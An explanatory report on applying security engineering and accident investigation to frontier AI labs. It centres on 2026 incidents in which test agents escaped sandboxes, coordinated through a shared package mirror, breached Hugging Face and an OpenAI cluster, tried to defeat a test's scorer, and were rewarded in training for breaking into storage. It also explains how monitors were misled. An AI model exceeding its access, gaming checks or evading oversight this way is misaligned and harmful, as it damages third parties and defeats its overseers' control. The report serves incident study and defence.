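# Security engineering and incident investigation applied to frontier AI labs

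## What do security engineers and accident investigators do, and what does an AI lab run?

Security engineers build computer systems, mainly software and networks, that keep serving their purpose even when someone tries to misuse them. Accident investigators work out how a failure happened and what would make it less likely to happen again. The best-known ones investigate aircraft, train and ship accidents. Both fields are now relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

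These labs increasingly run their models as agents, which use tools such as a command line or a browser to work through a task in many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models under test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such an event is both a security breach and an accident, since nobody at the lab intended it, so the people who examine it need concepts from both fields.

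### Security engineering in one example

Suppose an agent has to write and run a program that needs a software package, a ready-made library that programmers usually download from a public registry. The agent cannot finish the job without an internet connection, but an open connection would also let it download or send anything else.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each run had its own container, an isolated environment with a shell, Python and a package installer. A container is one form of sandbox, an environment meant to keep the program inside it from reaching other systems. The container sent package requests to a mirror, a server inside OpenAI's research environment that fetched packages from outside, so it did not contact public registries itself. Some workloads could also read web content through a cache with centrally enforced rules.

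An engineer reviewing this arrangement starts with a threat model, a written statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what those adversaries can do. OpenAI lists the risks its controls addressed: uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what each model had done on the network. The threat model determines how strong the mirror has to be. An ordinary commercial product is enough if the only concern is a careless agent visiting the wrong website, but if the requests may come from a skilled attacker who constantly probes for flaws, the mirror itself is a target.

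The rule of least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task needs. Here the agent needs to read packages, but it doesn't need to store files on the mirror or share a credential with other agents. A shared credential lets one run leave material for another and makes it harder to tell from the logs which run did what. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one until the company withdrew it from new workloads in early July 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) offers a rule of thumb that no single agent in a higher-risk use should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside all at once. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, also acknowledges in his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that a tightly limited agent is less useful.

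Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. Egress is traffic that leaves an environment, or a route by which it can leave. In the package example, the container has no direct egress, but the mirror does, and an agent that takes control of the mirror can use its connection. Defence in depth means using several independent controls, so that one failure does not cause the loss. A firewall beyond the mirror could restrict it to a short list of registries, and a virtual machine around the container could keep the agent away from the host computer. Making controls independent is difficult, because two barriers amount to one if the same administrator account can open both. OpenAI reports that since July it has required virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk model code and put separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster around it.

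Prevention sometimes fails, so security engineers also plan for detection and response. A package mirror's activity is predictable, so a new administrator account on it or a scan of neighbouring machines should raise an alarm. Engineers can also plant decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate program has reason to access, and set an alarm for any access. An alarm is of little use unless it reaches someone who can recognise what it means and has the authority to stop the run.

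### The incident response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on how organisations should prepare for and respond to cybersecurity incidents. NIST announced the current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The revision distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. An event is any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy.

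Under that definition, an agent that leaves its sandbox against policy has caused an incident even if it damages nothing. Writers on AI often define the term more narrowly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident must lead to harm, for instance to health, property, rights or critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a hazard. A security team therefore calls a harmless escape an incident, the OECD calls it a hazard, and an accident investigator would probably call it a near miss. Counts of "AI incidents" from different sources may differ for this reason alone.

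NIST's previous guide, from 2012, drew a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The revision therefore uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework:

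- Govern: set the strategy, expectations and policy, and monitor them.
- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks.
- Protect: use safeguards against those risks.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: act on a detected incident.
- Recover: restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself, while the other three functions run all the time and prepare for it. Lessons go back to all six functions as soon as someone learns them, even if recovery is still under way. Govern is important because the policy should state who may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the package example, switching off the mirror stops every run that depends on it, so an engineer on night duty should already know whether she is allowed to do it. The guidance also gives roles to lawyers, press officers,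 outside contractors and the owners of the affected systems. In a lab, those owners would include the research team whose run has to stop.

### What an accident investigator does differently

Incident responders have to stop the damage, which can destroy evidence. For example, wiping a compromised machine removes the intruder but also erases the intruder's traces. Accident investigators give priority to preserving evidence. US National Transportation Safety Board regulations (NTSB, 2022) require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until the Board takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, nobody may disturb the wreckage except to free people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should, if possible, first sketch, describe and photograph its original position.

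The investigators build a timeline from this evidence. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes an investigation that starts with the first notification, proceeds through fact-gathering and analysis, and leads to a statement of probable cause, a final report and recommendations. The Board's staff then follow up on the adoption of those recommendations. The phases overlap, and the Board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, during which an AI lab may replace its leading model more than once.

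Investigators expect to find several causes. In a 2008 working paper, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, treats a cause as an act, omission or condition whose removal would have prevented the occurrence or reduced the injuries, and notes that accidents require a number of factors to combine. Under EU rail law, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Contributing Factor* entry, a contributing factor made the event more likely, earlier or worse, but removing it would not have prevented the event. Suppose an agent escapes through a software flaw in the package mirror. The flaw is a cause, and a shared credential that let agents exchange tips is a contributing factor in the rail sense if the agent would have found the flaw later without it. The term is also used more loosely for any condition, including a cause, without which the incident would have been less likely or less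 severe.

Accident investigators leave it to others to assign blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international pattern for investigations, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives the prevention of future accidents as their sole objective. ICAO therefore wants a statement of causes to name the functions that fell short of the level needed for safety. For example, a report would record that the mirror's outgoing traffic had no filter, but would not call the network team careless.

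Cooperation is still compulsory. Under the rules in NTSB (2022), investigators can issue subpoenas, enter property and copy records, and the Board alone decides when and how to test the evidence. The Board may admit companies as parties to the investigation if their staff or products were involved in the accident and they can provide technical experts. It does not accept lawyers or insurers' representatives in that role.

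### Evaluation, audit, investigation and enforcement

Public discussion of AI labs often runs together four activities that answer different questions.

| Activity | Question | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | A score or a description of behaviour |
| Auditing controls | Do the safeguards exist, and do they work as the lab claims? | Findings against a standard or a stated claim |
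| Investigating an incident | How did this particular event come about? | A timeline, causes and recommendations |
| Enforcing a law | Did someone break a rule, and what follows? | An order, a penalty or a prosecution |

An evaluation often runs with some safeguards off, because the lab wants to know what the model can do without them. ExploitGym, the test in the July incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A high score is evidence about the model, but almost none about whether the sandbox would contain it. Finding that out requires an audit, and Meserole lists the usual methods, including internal security reviews and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

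The name of the organisation that examines a lab does not reliably show which activity it carried out. METR is a research organisation that evaluates models, but in August 2026 it and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the July breach. That was an investigation, not an audit of the lab's controls in general. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

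Aviation keeps investigation and enforcement in separate agencies. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable cause and can only recommend changes. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the regulator's own oversight may contribute to an accident. If an event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead.

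### The places in a lab

An AI lab runs several environments, each with different contents and different means of access. The arrangement varies between labs, and the details here come mostly from OpenAI's account of its own systems.

| Place | What it holds | Who or what can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Models in the making, training data and code | Researchers and infrastructure staff; the model itself, when a training task gives it tools |
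| Evaluation sandboxes | Test tasks and models, often with safeguards off | Researchers; the agent under test; agents in other runs, if they share a service |
| Internal deployment (the lab's use of models in its own work) | Released and unreleased models, with the code and documents they work on | Employees, and agents with whatever access employees give them |
| Customer deployment | Released models, their safeguards and customer data | The public and business customers, through an app or a programming interface |
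| Weight storage | Saved copies of models, known as checkpoints | Staff and systems that load or move them |
| Outside testing contractors | Access to a model, sometimes before release, and the contractor's own test systems | The contractor's staff, and the agent under test |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The research institute RAND published a report on the theft of weights, co-written by the chief executive of the security firm Irregular. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, outlines the report's 38 distinct ways to attack and five security levels for defending against adversaries that range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Labs also hold algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the training. In another report, RAND counts 44 ways to attack these insights and judges them harder to protect than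 weights because they are more widely spread. Copies of the weights can also be stored in several places. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

OpenAI protects its customer products with classifiers that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds and, in some cases, a second model that reviews risky actions. The research models in the July incident ran without these safeguards. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that adding the customer software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure is the company's own, from a test it devised after the incident. If this is even roughly right, a reviewer who examines only the customer product will miss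 the research systems, where the risk is greatest.

### A program that may look for a way out

Security engineers have confined hostile programs before. Analysts open malware in sandboxes, and web browsers treat the code on every page as untrusted. In these cases, the danger comes from an outsider who wrote the code. Incidents are usually pictured this way too, and all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues list describe something an attacker does. In an AI lab, however, the confined program is the lab's own product, working on a task the lab set with tools the lab supplied.

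An AI agent may look for a way out of its environment even when its task does not call for an attack. OpenAI reports that on May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet to complete. The task was accidentally impossible because it referred to files on Google Drive that the agent could not reach. After long reasoning, the agent tried to make the package mirror, one of the few tools available, fetch outside material for it. The attempt, which used a technique security engineers call server-side request forgery, failed.

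Meserole argues that these new capabilities do not require new security practices, though he grants that the model and the software around it fail in unpredictable ways that older methods were not designed for. He puts more trust in fixed controls on the environment and the tools, which limit the damage when the model misbehaves. OpenAI also keeps to the old fundamentals, but its threat model is harsher than it was before July. It now advises others to assume that a model may find unknown flaws, exploit them and attack the controls themselves. Under that assumption, the package mirror's adversaries include the agents it serves as well as outside thieves and spies.

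## How did OpenAI's agents come to breach Hugging Face in July 2026?

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the servers behind its public service. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another, but both measures had been failing since May.

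Three groups reconstructed the events from different evidence. OpenAI had its own logs and the agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions. Hugging Face had logs from its platform and from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's findings. METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

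These accounts are only partly independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and messages that Wijk and colleagues read, and only one transcript dated from before the July rebuild, so the history of May and June depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the most independent document, because it was published on July 16, before either company knew of the connection. It describes an entry through a malicious dataset, the theft of credentials and a spread into several clusters (groups of computers managed together). OpenAI's later report agrees on all three points.

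The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Control that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving notes for one another in the package mirror | Separate runs shared one service and one credential |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror | The mirror had a route outward that agents could misuse |
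| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the mirror | A software flaw turned ordinary access into full control |
| June 27 | An alert fires, and on-call staff let the run continue | Detection worked, but containment did not follow |
| July 4–6 | The mirror fails; OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds it | Repairs closed known routes and left the shared design in place |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | Leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board |
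| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and build a new board | The mirror was still shared and still connected outward |
| July 10 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | Users' credentials lay exposed in public |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Servers that handled untrusted uploads held powerful credentials |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | – |
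| July 19 | Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster; an alert fires | A publicly known flaw was open, and secrets were within reach |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach | – |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | – |

### Notes in a shared package service

The package mirror was OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI's earliest record of an agent writing a file to it dates from April 20. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the mirror asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and over time agents came to use the mirror as a message board.

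The agents could leave files for others to read without exploiting a flaw, because the credential that many research workloads shared for installing packages also allowed it. The containers were separated from one another, but that separation did not extend to Artifactory, the service they all used. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory's makers did not design it to hide one user's activity from another.

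On May 26, agents relied partly on tips from the board to exploit a flaw in the mirror and make it send requests to outside addresses for them. A restriction on where the mirror itself could connect should have blocked those requests.

Agents in an unrelated workload reached the internet the same day through OpenAI's web cache. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and one agent used an exposed credential to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July breach six weeks later, though agents in that breach also used exposed credentials and an outside relay.

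At about this time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had gained forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

The agents' control over the mirror grew on June 26, when agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how it renewed credentials and became administrators. They created their own accounts and installed scripts that let them run commands on the mirror until July 4.

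OpenAI's security monitoring detected part of this within a day. On June 27, it raised an alert that something in the research environment was scanning network ports, the numbered entry points through which computers accept connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the mirror to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

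OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. An investigator would want to know what the staff could see, whether unusual behaviour seemed normal to them in a hacking test, and whether they had authority to halt a research run. Without those answers, it is hard to tell whether individuals made a mistake or a rule left them no clear threshold. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has since begun to define who may stop a run.

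Heavy traffic from the run's agents made the mirror unavailable late on July 4, and the next day responders found the unauthorised account and scripts. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked exploitation of the flaw. A rebuilt mirror went online early on July 6 with new limits on requests, and new workloads no longer contained the shared credential. The rebuild also erased the message board.

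These repairs stopped three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror on July 6. But they mainly addressed the theft of administrator rights. The people leading the response did not know that agents had been coordinating through the mirror, although a research team had seen this in May and the on-call responders had seen it on June 27. When cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, agents in separate runs could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still connect to the internet.

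### From the rebuilt mirror to Hugging Face

The new barrier did not last long. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 on July 7, and OpenAI's logs show an agent reaching an outside website at 00:06 on July 8. That afternoon an agent found that it could create folders in the mirror without logging in, and by about 23:00 it was using folder names to ask for help. Removing the shared credential had closed one way for agents to communicate, but they could still use any place where one agent could write and another could read.

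The mirror also had weaknesses other than the one OpenAI had blocked. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) noted that JFrog's release notes later listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. On the night of July 9, for example, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it went through the mirror, which those controls trusted.

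A second safeguard could have detected this activity. OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

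Agents had already gained access to a machine outside OpenAI on the morning of July 9, when they took control of an application that did not require authentication. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using the application to run CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym. From then on, the agents could run programs and send requests from that machine, which OpenAI's network controls did not cover. Modal has confirmed that its underlying platform was not compromised.

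The agents also needed a way to act as Hugging Face users. On July 10, an agent found credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 with write access to the site, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that the agent quickly found to be working. The users or the platform should have revoked the credentials once they became public. Agents also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen none succeed.

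At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face server that processed uploaded datasets opened one that an agent had prepared, and returned some of the server's configuration, including live credentials. By 16:07, agents were running commands on a server of this kind. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single server process to administrative control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face should have isolated the processing of untrusted files from the rest of its production systems and limited what those servers' credentials could access.

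By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed the change, but the proposal was closed and the change didn't enter Hugging Face's products. According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier reprints, the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers and found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or packages.

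A chance event may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which. The remaining agents still copied source code on July 13, so Hugging Face's decision to cut off their access that day mattered. But the group was much smaller by then, so this is weak evidence that cutting off access would have contained all of the original agents.

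### How many agents took part

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its classifiers against cyberattacks switched off.

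Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the message board. Agents assigned work to one another, set up mailboxes and agreed on words for claiming or pausing a task. One agent, which inherited the notes of the board's founder, sent hundreds of assignments.

Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Most of the agents launched never used the board, so these figures do not describe how a typical OpenAI agent behaves. The breach was hard to stop by ending individual runs, because a run's discoveries and credentials remained available to the others after it ended.

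### The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster

Agents also attacked the infrastructure they were running on. OpenAI treats this as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. From July 9, agents tried to replace a trusted CyberGym program in the mirror's storage with one they controlled. The replacement reached the storage, but OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it.

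On July 13, agents stole the mirror's signing key, the secret it uses to certify that a credential is genuine. They could then issue themselves administrator credentials at will, so revoking a particular credential would no longer shut them out. Agents left key material in mirror storage that anyone in the environment could read. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found it and restored administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in.

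In another evaluation run on July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to get from the mirror's container to the machine running it. A faster software update might have prevented this. The limits on what that machine and its accounts could reach also failed to contain the agents. That day, agents gained administrator control of the cluster and read 956 entries in OpenAI's cloud store for passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

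At 12:03, before most of these events, the monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts associated with the mirror and raised the alert that led to the discovery. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs three minutes later. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this compromise because it fell outside their agreed scope, so the evidence for it comes from OpenAI and its hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

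### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. It reported that an autonomous agent system was responsible but said it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had broken in, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company and, as a routine step, asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face's reply that it had already done so revealed the connection between the agents and the breach. OpenAI's report adds that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the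 network name of OpenAI's mirror and the same storage account. These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because Hugging Face had collected its data before it had any reason to suspect OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21 and added on July 28 that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

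### Why the agents kept going

The agents that drove the attack were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent that solves its task can finish, and so has less time to find the board. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more often, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow.

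It is less clear how many tasks were truly impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate of 30 to 40%, which would be about 270 to 360 of OpenAI's 898 tasks. They call a task impossible if nobody can use the specified flaw to obtain the flag, whereas OpenAI counted tasks that no model had solved. Some of those unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard. An agent may also have obtained the right flag for an impossible task by another route, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agent got it. If the estimate holds for OpenAI's set, at least 70 or so impossible tasks must have been counted as solved in this way.

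The sources also disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they meant to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same on July 21. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the correct answer. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without the specified flaw. Records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might show them how to deceive the scorer.

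Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported. They could read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not, although they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI itself also wrote in August that most of the agents already had the correct flag. The two aims overlap, since a worked solution that used the specified flaw would have satisfied the imagined check on any solvable task. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. The check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

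Messages from other agents helped to overcome some agents' hesitation. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued because other agents could use the same shared tools.

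The main model had probably learned some of these habits in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that, as training went on, agents more often probed the surrounding infrastructure and shared data with agents they were not supposed to communicate with. Some of this behaviour was rewarded. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing it, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. The model's training also overlapped with the period when the first message board existed and the mirror gave internet access, which OpenAI thinks likely made the idea of a second board more obvious. Responders erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt the mirror in July, but the model that resumed the tests had already trained in an environment where such methods worked.

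## Were the other incidents of 2026 ordinary security failures?

The agents in the July breach exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of OpenAI's research environment. In the six other cases that labs and testers described in detail in 2026, the agents reached the internet without having to defeat a control. In five of these the connection was open by mistake, and in the sixth the testers had allowed it deliberately. Ordinary network restrictions would probably have prevented all six. They would not have changed what the agents would do if they got online, and people disagree about how much that matters.

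All six cases happened in cybersecurity evaluations that ran without the classifiers used in public products. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Anthropic (2026) added an older case in a post that Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9. OpenAI (2026) disclosed an attack on a website on August 4. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, published its *Incident Report* (2026) the same day.

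| When (2026) | Model and what it reached | Immediate cause | Who noticed | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6: an outside party's machine and one person's data | Internet connection open by mistake | Anthropic, in August | At least six months after the intrusion |
| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7: a company's user database | Connection open by mistake; the company's name matched the fictional target's | Anthropic, on July 24 | From July 27 |
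| April to July | Claude Mythos 5: 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security vendor's database | Connection open by mistake | Anthropic, on July 24 | From July 27 |
| April to July | Internal Anthropic research model: a company's application | Connection open by mistake | Anthropic, on July 24 | From July 27 |
| Not published | OpenAI model: a real website | Connection open by mistake; the site's name matched the fictional target's | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | By August 4 |
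| July 25–28 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: a GitHub project, its maintainer, other people and outside services | Internet access allowed, with too few limits on its use | AISI, on July 28 | GitHub heard by August 4 |

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and dates the earliest to April, so at least one organisation probably went about three months without a warning. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions on their own.

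Other cases are known only in outline. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* mentions breakouts at Meta and at Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, and reports that Meta was still investigating how its agents had compromised outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model involved in the July breach had also escaped internal sandboxes in other tests. Without knowing the route each agent took, nobody can say whether a standard control would have stopped it.

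### Open connections at one contractor

Anthropic's four cases and OpenAI's website case all took place in test environments built by Irregular, which both labs use for evaluations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that followed from a misunderstanding with Irregular. But a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the sandbox had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, the missing control was a clear agreement about what the environment could reach, and a review of Irregular's settings alone might have found nothing wrong.

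Once online, the agents mostly used basic techniques. The Opus 4.7 agent spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found a real company with almost the same name. The agent attacked that company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account. OpenAI's case began with a similar coincidence, and the model appears to have exploited a basic flaw in the site. Neither lab names its victim, so it is unclear whether it was the same in both cases. Irregular could have avoided the coincidence by checking whether the fictional name was already in use.

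Claude Mythos 5 did much more to reach its target. It read in a document that a user at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public Python package registry. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to register an address and for money to buy the number. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it was published, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials, and Claude Mythos 5 used them to enter that vendor's live database.

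The other two agents lost access to their targets. The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials from an exposed debugging page. The early Opus 4.6 agent cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The agent's command to abandon the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and it tried seven more times. It then took administrator control of an outside party's machine with a password it had found in a file on that machine.

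Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is plausible in every case, but checking the agent's own container would have caught only some of the open routes, such as the Opus 4.7 container's direct internet access. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise. The internal research model went through its target machines, which had their own connections, as the Opus 4.6 agent had done months earlier. To find these routes, a tester would have had to try every machine and credential the agent could reach. Penetration testers do this routinely, though it takes longer than checking a container's configuration.

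A reliable way to give up might also have helped. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model quit within four turns in every replay that began where it had lost its target. In replays that began later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

### Anthropic's search of its past evaluations

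On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so the review relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look through the material. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently, and found the January case among them. The first review depended on Anthropic knowing which environments were connected to the internet, and a mistaken belief about this had led to the incidents.

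Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber evaluations and from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain dozens more such cases, but weaker evidence that they contain none. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The reviewer was a Claude model, and Anthropic's tests show that a model's written reasoning can mislead such a reviewer. One Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed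 the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record up to August supports this, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the first search and the January case came to light during preparations for an outside review. Anthropic has since built monitors that block an agent's actions as they happen. It reports that the monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

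### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates do not reliably predict how often such behaviour would recur, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left.

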